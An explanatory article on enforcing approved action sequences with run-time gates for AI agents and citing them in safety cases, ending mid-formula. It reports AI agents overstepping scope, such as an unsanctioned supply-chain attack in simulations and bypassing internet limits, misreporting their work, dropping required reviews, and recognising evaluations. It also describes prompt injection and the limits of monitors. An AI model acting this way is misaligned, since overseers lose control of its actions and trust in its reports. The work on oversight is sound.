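# Enforced Approved Action Sequences as Safety-Case Evidence for AI Agents

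## Safety cases, AI agents and approved action sequences

An approved action sequence is an ordered list of actions for an AI agent that someone has approved before the agent starts work. A separate program can enforce these lists by executing an action only if it comes next in one of them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases. A developer whose agent can act only along approved sequences may want to cite that restriction in a safety case, and the question is how much of the case it can support.

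### How an agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and issuing actions. Most current agents are built around a language model, which produces only text. The developer surrounds the model with ordinary software that gives it the task and describes the available tools, including each tool's name and arguments. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software calls the tool and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it.

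An action is any such request, together with its arguments, that can change something outside the agent. "Pay 40 euros to this supplier" is an action, and the recipient and the amount are part of it. Reading a log file is not an action because it changes nothing. An action's effect is the change it makes in the world when executed. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from first action to last, and its action sequence is the ordered list of actions executed. At any moment in the run, the part executed so far is a prefix of that sequence.

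*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists many forms that an agent's actions can take, including tool calls in coding agents, requests to another company's API, web browser operations and signed messages from a digital wallet. In each case, a program other than the model has to carry out the request, and the request can be checked at that point.

### A software-release agent

Consider an agent that releases new versions of the code behind a public website. It has four actions:

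- select a version for release;
- record a review, which writes an entry in the release log that a version has passed review;
- route live traffic, meaning the requests of real users, to a version;
- roll back, which returns live traffic to the version that served it before.

The first three come from *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which uses them to build a minimal example of steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

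The hazard is unreviewed code serving the public, because it might charge customers twice or expose their records. Zhu and Wang use two true-or-false variables: *u* is true when the selected version is unreviewed, and *p* is true when production traffic goes to the selected version. The forbidden state is *u* ∧ *p*, in which both are true. Either can be true alone without this hazard, since an unreviewed version does no harm if no user reaches it, and sending users to a reviewed version is the purpose of a release.

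An agent can reach the forbidden state without hostile intent. In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent's task is to diagnose a failed deployment. Partway through, it revises its plan and replaces the original completion condition with an easier one, "production responds". Routing users to the unreviewed version satisfies the new condition, so the agent drops the review from its plan.

### Testing the model

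The developer of the release agent could run the model on many releases, count how often it skips the review, and use the count to argue that the model behaves well. OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 illustrate how quickly such evidence can become outdated. When OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

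In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports two reasons from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task hits obstacles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

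Results also depend heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target depends on, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The same model scored zero on OpenAI's own measure of overstepping. The two results are compatible because the scenarios differed and the institute tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, but a safety case that quoted only one of them would mislead its reader. The institute also noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour, so it may act differently in real work. This problem may be growing. OpenAI found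 that the November model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

### Approved set, gate and refusal

The alternative is to rest at least part of the claim on something other than the model. The approved set is the collection of all action sequences that the developer, or whoever else has the authority, permits in advance. It can be a list or a rule that describes the sequences. For the release agent a short approved set might contain, for every version *v*, the sequence

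select *v*, record review of *v*, route traffic to *v*

and the same sequence with a roll back at the end.

The gate is a component outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect, and either executes it or refuses to execute it. If *A* is the approved set, *s* is the sequence of actions executed so far and *a* is the proposed action, the gate executes *a* only if some sequence in *A* begins with *s* followed by *a*.

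Suppose the agent proposes to select version 4.2. An approved sequence begins with that action, so the gate executes it. The agent next proposes to route traffic to 4.2. No approved sequence begins with a selection followed directly by routing, so the gate blocks the action and users stay on the old version. If the agent then proposes to record a review of 4.2, the gate allows that, and afterwards it allows the routing. The run may also stop at any point, for instance if the agent crashes after its first action, so whoever approves a sequence also approves every prefix of it.

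The arguments matter as much as the names of the actions. A review of version 4.1 does not permit the agent to proceed with version 4.2. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports a test case in which the language model stated the permission correctly, then selected an action with an extra period in the name of the object it was to act on. The software around the model rejected the action. This was the model's only failure to apply the policy correctly in the 480 cases where it made the selection alone, but it still left an error for the outside check to catch.

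Real systems often give more than two answers. Zhu and Wang's checker, which judges changes to the agent's plan as well as individual effects, can allow a change, deny it, declare the question indeterminate, or suspend the work until someone reauthorises it. The change goes ahead only if the checker allows it. Engineers say that such a checker "fails closed", because it blocks the change when it cannot decide. As Zhu and Wang acknowledge, missing evidence can therefore halt legitimate work. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* also allows for an observe-only mode, in which the system records an action without stopping it. A component in that mode is not a gate, though its records may help investigators afterwards.

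*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several existing systems of this general type. Progent applies a fixed procedure to every tool call, using rules about tool names and arguments. AgentSpec gives developers a small language for writing constraints, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. FORGE's policies can depend on what has already happened in the run, which is necessary for enforcing any sequence.

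Evidence about a gate differs from evidence about a model because a gate can be a small piece of conventional software with a fixed rule. Engineers can read it, test it exhaustively over a small set of actions, or sometimes verify it by mathematical proof. Zhu and Wang assume that an adversary may control the agent's plans, the documents it retrieves and the arguments of its actions. They trust a short list of components outside the model, such as the checker and the adapter that carries out approved effects. If those components work as assumed, the guarantee holds whether the model is GPT-6 Astra or its less disciplined successor. A developer could then keep a persistent model and rely on the gate to enforce limits, which would ease the trade-off that Jain described.

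A persistent agent that is refused an action may look for another way to reach the same goal, and outside restrictions have gaps. Mint reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines work on the model's alignment with sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

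### Two defaults

A gate needs a rule for actions that nobody anticipated. It can refuse every action that hasn't been approved ("refuse unless approved") or execute every action that hasn't been prohibited ("allow unless forbidden"). Suppose the release agent discovers a maintenance command that rewrites the traffic settings directly, and the gate checks that command before it runs. If the developer never considered the command, "allow unless forbidden" lets the agent use it to send users to unreviewed code. "Refuse unless approved" blocks the command, even when it is the right way to repair an outage.

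GPT-6 Astra showed this difference in the UK institute's simulations. The instructions in some tests explicitly prohibited anything not listed as in scope. According to Eastern Eye, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The instructions prohibited actions by default, but the model reasoned as if they were allowed by default. A gate that blocks every unapproved action would have enforced the prohibition regardless of the model's reasoning, provided that the attack had to pass through the gate.

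In a safety case based on a list of prohibitions, the developer has to argue that the list includes every dangerous thing the agent could do. With an approved set, the developer instead has to argue that everything in the set is safe, which is usually easier when the set is small. An approved set uses the "refuse unless approved" default by definition, but a set so broad that it permits nearly everything loses most of this advantage.

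### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases could be used for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. A reviewer, preferably an independent one, examines the case before it goes to the decision-maker, which may be a board of directors or a regulator. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

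A safety case has five parts.

- The claim states the outcome that the developer wants to establish. For the release agent it is that unreviewed code does not serve the public.
- The argument explains why the evidence is relevant and why it is enough.
- The evidence consists of things a reviewer can inspect, such as test results, proofs, logs and expert reports.
- The context fixes the system and the setting: this website, these four actions, this version of the gate.
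- An assumption is something the case takes as true without proving it, for example that an entry in the release log means a competent person really did review the code.

Buhl and colleagues group context and assumptions as the scope of the case, and call the top claim an objective. In their illustration for a widely available model, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope includes a margin for later improvements to the model, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed that margin.

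They insist that a safety case's claim be about an outcome. A claim about a product ("the system has a gate") or a process ("we tested the gate with the best available methods") may be true even of a company whose users are running unreviewed code. Similarly, a record of perfectly enforced approved sequences is only a fact about a product until an argument connects it to harm avoided.

Buhl and colleagues also distinguish the kinds of argument a developer might make. For current models, the developer can argue that the system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. For more dangerous systems, the developer would have to show either that safeguards contain the danger or that the system will not cause catastrophic harm even though it could. Test results on the model's conduct belong to the last argument, and a gate belongs to the argument from safeguards.

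Buhl and colleagues cite the objection that safety cases can create false assurance because a sound one is hard to write and review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Two notations

People who write safety cases often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), is named after its three basic elements. The example below shows a three-line case for the release agent in each notation.

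| Line of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed code does not serve the public while the release agent is in use. | Goal | Claim |
| The gate refuses to route traffic to a version unless a review of that version is on record. | Second goal, supporting the first | Argument |
| In tests, the gate refused every attempt to route traffic to a version with no review on record. | Solution | Evidence |

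The "solution" in GSN is a reference to evidence. The middle line in GSN is a claim that needs its own support, and an author can add an element called a strategy to explain the step between the two goals. In CAE, the middle line is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. GSN also has separate symbols for context and assumptions, while an author using only the three basic elements of CAE has to include them in the wording of the claims or add further claims.

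A neat diagram can make a weak argument hard to notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, warned that a GSN chart starts from a top goal that already asserts safety, so the people drawing it may collect support for a conclusion they have assumed. The release agent's chart is open to the same criticism. Its third line supports the second fairly directly, since both concern what the gate does. The second line supports the first much less directly, because that step rests on five premises. Two of these are that every approved sequence is safe and that traffic can reach a version only through the gate, and the tests in the third line establish neither.

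## Permitted actions and permitted sequences

The simplest gate holds a list of permitted actions, called an allowlist. It executes any proposed action on the list and refuses the rest. Organisations have long controlled software this way, for instance by letting a program read a database but not send email. A set of approved sequences takes more work to write and enforce, but it is worthwhile when the danger comes from the order or combination of actions, as it does for the release agent.

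### Same actions, different order

Zhu and Wang compare two runs that both begin with the agent selecting an unreviewed version. In the safe run, the agent records a review of the version and then routes live traffic to it. In the unsafe run, the agent routes live traffic to the version without recording a review. All three actions are on the allowlist because every normal release needs them.

A gate without memory receives the same final request in both runs and compares it with the same list, so it must either execute the request in both or refuse it in both. If it executes the request, the unsafe run releases unreviewed code to the public. If it refuses, the agent can never release anything, even in the safe run.

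Zhu and Wang prove the general point with two abstract actions, *a* and *b*. Either is safe alone, but *a* followed by *b* is not. The approved set is therefore {ε, *a*, *b*}, where ε is the empty sequence that starts every run. When the agent proposes *b*, a gate that checks only the current action has no record of whether *a* has already happened. Executing *b* allows the forbidden sequence *ab* in some runs, and refusing it blocks a harmless *b* in others. No allowlist of individual actions avoids both errors. Zhu and Wang present this as an instance of a result that computer-security researchers had already established for access control.

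The same problem arises with confidential data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Both steps are routine, but together they may leak what the agent read. Ordinary access control can remove the agent's permission to send email, but it can't do so only in runs where the agent has opened confidential records. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its example also shows that a record of actions alone can be insufficient. Reading a database is not strictly an action, but a gate has to log the read to stop the email. Zhu and Wang's design allows for logging reads where they affect a later permission.

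### A state machine for the release agent

A state machine is a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. The state machine below describes the release agent's approved set for any version *v*.

```
Start
  ↓  select v
Selected
  ↓  record review of v
Reviewed
  ↓  route traffic to v
Live
  ↓  roll back
Finished
```

The gate stores the current state and the version number. It executes a proposed action only if an arrow labeled with that action leaves the current state, and then moves to the next state. The table shows both runs for version 4.2.

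| Run | Proposed action | On the allowlist? | Current state | Result in the state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | select 4.2 | yes | Start | execute, move to Selected |
| Safe | record review of 4.2 | yes | Selected | execute, move to Reviewed |
| Safe | route traffic to 4.2 | yes | Reviewed | execute, move to Live |
| Unsafe | select 4.2 | yes | Start | execute, move to Selected |
| Unsafe | route traffic to 4.2 | yes | Selected | refuse, stay in Selected |

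The allowlist permits the routing request in both runs, but the state machine executes it only in the safe run, where the current state is Reviewed. In the unsafe run, the state is still Selected, so the state machine rejects the request.

The gate needs to store only one state name and one version number, not the full history of the run, because all histories that lead to the same state permit the same next actions. A developer could also keep this information outside the gate. Before routing traffic to 4.2, the gate could look in the release log for a review of 4.2, which would distinguish the two runs without the gate storing anything. The check would then be only as reliable as the log. If someone withdrew the review between the check and the routing, the gate would act on outdated information. Zhu and Wang guard against this by giving the relevant facts version numbers and requiring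 the agent to obtain a fresh authorisation when those facts change.

### Ninety-six matched cases

Zhu and Wang tested their own mechanism in a preprint of October 2026. They wrote 48 workflow templates, covering software, data, administrative and infrastructure work, and made two cases from each, with the same starting state and tools. The agent's plan stays within the approved task in the benign case and departs from it in the drifted case, for example by putting actions in the wrong order or widening the scope from one account to all accounts.

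They ran all 96 cases through their mechanism and five simpler checkers. All six completed the 48 benign cases. The results for the 48 drifted cases differed widely:

| Checker | Stopped in advance | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist without memory | 4 | 33 |
| Allowlist for each goal, with its resources | 9 | 33 |
| Check of each step against the declared purpose | 9 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 |
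| Check of the whole history and proposed continuation | 37 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full mechanism | 48 | 0 |

The final-state check detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after the agent had caused them. Adding the declared purpose or a goal's resources to an allowlist prevented a few more departures but no more forbidden states. Only the checkers that used the history prevented all the forbidden states.

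The history-aware checker let 11 drifted cases run to completion. None reached a forbidden state, but all broke a rule that the recorded sequence did not capture. In five, the agent extended its task to resources outside the approved scope. In another five, it relied on an authorisation that had expired because the policy or the system's state had changed. In the last, it combined the results of separate subtasks without the evidence that the combination was permitted. Recording the affected account as an argument of every action might expose some of the scope violations, but it would not expose an expired authorisation, because the same sequence can be acceptable before a policy change and unacceptable after it.

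These numbers come from a finite domain in which Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and the rules and chose what information each checker received. The history-aware checker did not receive the fields containing the 11 violations, so it could not have caught them. Half of the templates take their task shape from public benchmarks, but the departures are scripted, and no language model produced them during the test. The 48 out of 48 result therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed on these cases. For this reason, Zhu and Wang report exact counts and do not estimate how often real agents would drift or how often the mechanism would fail in use.

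### How far an allowlist can go

A list of single actions performs much better against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested their system against this attack. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

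Progent has a language model draw up an allowlist for each task before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and it revises the list as the run proceeds. For instance, once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts the permission to post to that recipient only. A conventional program compares each new list with the old one and applies the change automatically if the new list permits nothing extra. Otherwise, the change requires approval. Sending email to a stranger is not on the list, so Progent blocks it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

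On AgentDojo, a public test of such attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the list. With no revisions during the run, the initial list cut the AgentDojo share to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a fixed list of single actions.

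This is consistent with Zhu and Wang's result. An injected instruction often calls for an action that the user's task never needs, and an allowlist tailored to the task will block it. In Zhu and Wang's pair, however, the task needs every action. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

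### Five ways to write an approved set

When order does matter, the developer needs a way to describe the permitted sequences. The table writes the release agent's rule in five forms.

| Form | The release rule in this form | What a reviewer has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | select 4.2, record review of 4.2, route traffic to 4.2; then the same for 4.3, and so on | every sequence |
| State machine | the diagram above | every arrow out of every state |
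| Temporal rule | before traffic goes to *v*, the log must contain a review of *v* | the rule and everything it leaves open |
| Pre-approved plan | select the newest version, request a review, and route traffic if it passes | every branch of the plan |
| Contract on each tool | routing to *v* requires the fact "*v* is reviewed", and recording a review adds that fact | each tool's conditions and how they combine |

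An explicit list of permitted sequences is the easiest form to understand, but it soon becomes too long to manage. An agent with 20 tools that takes 10 steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³. A reviewer who judged one per second would need more than 300,000 years. If each tool also accepted 100 different arguments, there would be 2,000 possible actions at each step and about 10³³ sequences. The developer needs to list only the safe and useful ones, but their number also grows quickly with the length of the task.

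Running tasks in parallel increases the number of possible sequences because their actions can interleave. Two subtasks of five actions each can interleave in 252 ways, and two of six actions each in 924. Zhu and Wang's prototype stores permitted continuations as a list and accepts at most 256 for each goal. If a goal has more, the prototype blocks the change. On their computer, the median time for one decision rose from 0.17 milliseconds with four continuations to 23.5 milliseconds with 256.

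A state machine with five states and 20 tools has only 100 combinations of state and tool to review, and it can cover runs of any length. But the reviewer no longer looks at individual sequences, so they have to be convinced that every path through the machine is safe, including paths nobody anticipated. The same is true of the other compact forms.

### Temporal rules

A temporal rule constrains the order of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses such rules for customer service agents. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. The agent must already have called the tool that looks up a customer by email address, and the call must have succeeded. The customer found must also own the order, which prevents a customer who has proved her own identity from seeing someone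 else's order.

Agent-C keeps a record of calls and their results. For each proposed call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate new calls until one is permitted or the attempts run out.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. One would expect perfect compliance if the checker works and its rules match the ones used for scoring, but the compliance score doesn't measure whether those rules were the right ones.

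AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches a rule to an event, such as an attempted money transfer. For example, it can ask the user to confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and every hazardous action in their tests of simulated household robots. Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with Agent-C on their own tasks, using openly available models. Compliance averaged 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C, but Kamath and colleagues developed Agent-C themselves.

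An AgentSpec rule intervenes only when its event occurs and its condition holds, so an action that no rule covers goes ahead. A temporal rule about routing traffic permits every sequence that never routes traffic, including one that deletes the release log. The developer has to combine such rules with an allowlist so that anything outside the approved set is refused by default.

Translating requirements into formal rules also introduces errors. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. The rules had a precision of 95.56%, so few of their alarms were false, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic about using recent models for this step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark it covers,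 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning.

Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results on similar customer service tasks were the opposite, possibly because it steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only refusing unsafe ones. Both findings are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

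### Plans and contracts

With a pre-approved plan, the agent commits to a course of action before it reads untrusted material. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed to defend against prompt injection, works this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. Because the plan is already fixed, a malicious email can't add a step to it. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks these labels at every tool call, which can stop the email's contents from being used as, for example, the recipient of a payment.

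*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo CaMeL was substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or adding defensive wording to the prompt, though it completed somewhat fewer tasks. CaMeL's plans are written in Python, which makes them harder to review because some features of the language obscure what a program will do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions. According to Zhu and Wang, a later system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a state machine and checks it against temporal rules before execution. A developer can therefore combine several of these forms.

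A plan suits a task when the agent can foresee how the task will go. If a deployment fails for an unexpected reason, the agent has to change the plan, and the approval of the old plan doesn't cover the new one. Zhu and Wang designed a mechanism for this case that compares each revision with what remains of the approved task, taking into account what the agent has already done.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches rules to individual tools. Each tool has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can call it, and a postcondition, which its result must satisfy. ToolGate keeps a record of established facts and checks preconditions against it. The permitted order follows from these conditions, so nobody has to write it down. For example, if routing requires a reviewed version and only the review tool can establish that a version has been reviewed, the review has to come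 first.

The postcondition offers less protection than the precondition. ToolGate checks it after the tool has run and discards a result that fails. This keeps false information out of the record, but it can't undo a payment or a deletion. Liu and colleagues measured task completion, not how much harm ToolGate prevented. With GPT-5.2, for example, ToolGate's success rate on a set of repository management tasks was 45.45%, compared with 39.39% for the best other method. A safety case could use such a figure to show that the contracts leave the agent able to work, but would need other evidence that they keep it safe.

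### Two older ideas

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues described programs by their sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They recorded short sequences of calls while programs such as a mail server ran normally, then treated later sequences missing from the record as signs of a possible break-in. The record serves a similar purpose to an approved set, but it contains what a program has done in the past, not what someone has judged to be safe. Their method also raised an alarm instead of refusing the call.

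Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and three colleagues introduced in 2005, is closer to a gate. Before a program runs, a tool works out from its code which jumps between instructions are legitimate. Checks inserted into the program then stop it if an attacker tries to divert it elsewhere. The idea has carried over to agents. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites the 2005 paper alongside a recent defence called prompt control-flow integrity. The main difference is that an agent built on a language model has no code for its task from which a tool could extract the permitted paths. Someone has to write them or, as in CaMeL, have a model write them as a program before the run begins.

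## What a run-time gate can enforce

Once someone has written an approved set, a gate can enforce it, but only within limits that better engineering can't remove. The gate has to respond to each proposed action immediately, based on what the agent has done so far in the run and without information about what it will do next. This is enough to enforce some rules but not others, and computer scientists had mostly worked out which ones before language-model agents existed.

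### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A rule divides all possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones. Let *P* be the set of permitted runs. *P* is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. In symbols, every run *x* outside *P* has a finite prefix *u* such that

*uy* ∉ *P* for every continuation *y*.

Such a *u* is called a bad prefix. Suppose the release agent must follow the rule "never route traffic to a version before its review is on record". If it selects version 4.2 and then routes traffic to it with no review on record, that sequence is a bad prefix. Recording a review afterwards or rolling back doesn't undo the violation, because the public has already received unreviewed code. A gate enforces the rule by refusing the action that would complete the bad prefix, in this case routing traffic to 4.2.

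By contrast, the gate never has an action to refuse under the rule "every version the agent selects eventually goes live". An agent that has only selected 4.2 can still satisfy this rule, however long it waits, so no finite prefix is bad. Rules that any finite run can still go on to satisfy are liveness properties.

"Safety" in this technical sense doesn't imply protection from harm. "Never roll back a release" is a safety property because a single rollback permanently violates it, but enforcing it could leave a faulty version in public use.

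### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He derived three conditions that a rule must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the rule forbids a prefix, it also forbids every continuation of that prefix. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a forbidden prefix through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
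- Every forbidden run becomes recognisable as forbidden after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, so a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties. A gate refuses a single action and lets the agent continue instead of terminating it, but Schneider notes that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

The table applies the result to four rules for the release agent.

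| Rule | Safety property? | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic goes to a version before its review is on record. | Yes | Yes, by refusing the routing |
| Every selected version eventually goes live. | No | No |
| The agent rolls back within ten minutes of a fault. | Yes | No, because refusing actions doesn't stop the clock |
| Outgoing messages reveal nothing about customer records. | No | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

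A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can prevent the event that completes the bad prefix. The ten-minute rule is a safety property, but the event that completes its bad prefix is the passage of time, which a monitor cannot prevent.

The rule about customer records fails the first of Schneider's conditions. Whether a message reveals something about a record depends on what the agent would have sent if the record had been different, but a gate has access only to the current run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a customer record", but this also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a gate that refuses every action enforces every safety property that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing.

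A developer can also combine safety properties by placing gates one after the other, such as an allowlist and a temporal rule. A run that passes both gates satisfies both rules. Schneider expected such monitors to be useful in safety-critical systems because most requirements on those systems are safety properties.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor could also hold an action back, wait to see what the program does next, and release the action later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analyse such monitors, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. It must be sound, meaning everything it releases obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

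Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's earlier *Edit Automata* (2003) illustrates the idea with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. When a customer tries to take apples, the monitor, an edit automaton, notes the request without carrying it out. If she then pays for the same number, the monitor releases both actions together. If she does something else, it issues a warning and drops the request. The rule is not a safety property, since a customer who has taken apples can still pay for them. The monitor can enforce it anyway because it withholds the apples until the customer pays. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

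Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property that permits doing nothing, provided a computer can check whether a finite run obeys it. An infinitely long run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. For example, if the rule is that the customer must complete every purchase, an endless series of completed purchases obeys it because the run obeys the rule again after each payment. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor enforces that rule by holding back every action until the audit.

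This extra power disappears when an action is irreversible and the agent needs its result. Consider the rule "every payment is followed by a confirmation", where the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the agent issued the confirmation. But the bank creates the reference number only when it makes the payment, so the agent can't write the confirmation while the payment is held. If the monitor releases the payment and the agent then crashes, the money has gone and no confirmation follows. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for email, where a monitor can't hold a message until the reply arrives because the reply comes only after the message is sent.

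Agents usually work this way, since the model receives the result of one action before it chooses the next. *Edit Automata* proves that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if the monitor must release each acceptable action before it checks the next one and the program can attempt any actions in any order.

Holding back actions still works where the developer can stage the agent's work. For example, a coding agent can edit a private copy of the files, and a monitor can publish the edits together once the whole set passes its checks. This protection doesn't cover actions that affect anything outside the copy.

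### A prefix of something approved

Suppose that the approved set contains one sequence for moving 100 euros: debit account A, then credit account B. The rule "complete exactly this sequence" is not a safety property, because an agent that has made only the debit can still make the credit. The gate has to allow the debit, since the approved sequence begins with it. After that, it can refuse wrong actions but can't make the agent take the right one. It therefore enforces a weaker rule, which permits every prefix of the approved sequence:

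{ε, debit A, debit A · credit B}

Here is what can happen in four runs through a gate that works perfectly.

| The agent proposes | Actions executed | Prefix of an approved sequence? | Transfer finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| debit A, credit B | debit A, credit B | yes | yes |
| credit B, then nothing | none | yes | no |
| debit A, then nothing | debit A | yes | no |
| debit A, credit C, then nothing | debit A | yes | no |

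In the last two runs, 100 euros left account A without reaching account B. In the final run, the gate correctly blocked a credit to the wrong account, and the agent gave up. Blocking an action can leave a sequence unfinished, which can itself cause harm.

A working gate guarantees at every moment that the executed sequence *s* is a prefix of some sequence in the approved set *A*. It doesn't guarantee that *s* is, or will ever become, a complete sequence in *A*. Schneider gives an example in which a monitor restricts what a seller may do after a customer has paid, but the seller can still stop without delivering the service.

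The gap is wider when the approved sequences contain loops. Suppose the developer approves a debit, then any number of postponements, then a credit. Every approved run ends with the credit, but an agent that postpones forever never produces a bad prefix, so the gate has to allow each postponement.

A gate that tracks the state of the run could at least report that a transfer is unfinished. But according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), many existing guardrails have rules about what is forbidden and do not track the task's progress. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees from run-time monitors cover only one step or a few steps, and that no current system reliably turns safe actions into safely completed tasks at scale.

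A developer who needs a guarantee of completion has to get it from another component. One option is a single "transfer" action that the bank's database carries out either entirely or not at all. Another is software that always completes or reverses a pending debit. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a separate tool has already added instructions to every program to close its open files on exit. A monitor that can only stop programs can then let them open files, because those instructions will close them. In all these designs, the claim that the sequence finishes depends on the other component, so the safety case needs evidence about it.

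### An exact boundary for agent gates

Ray's July 2026 preprint, *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts these results to gates for AI agents. In Ray's model, actions carry data such as recipients and amounts, and their effects are irreversible. As with edit automata, the gate must be sound and transparent, but transparency is stricter here because the gate may never delay, block or change an action in a run that obeys the rule.

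Let Good(*P*) be the set of finite sequences that contain no bad prefix. For any rule *P* that permits at least one run, Ray proves that

a deterministic gate can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

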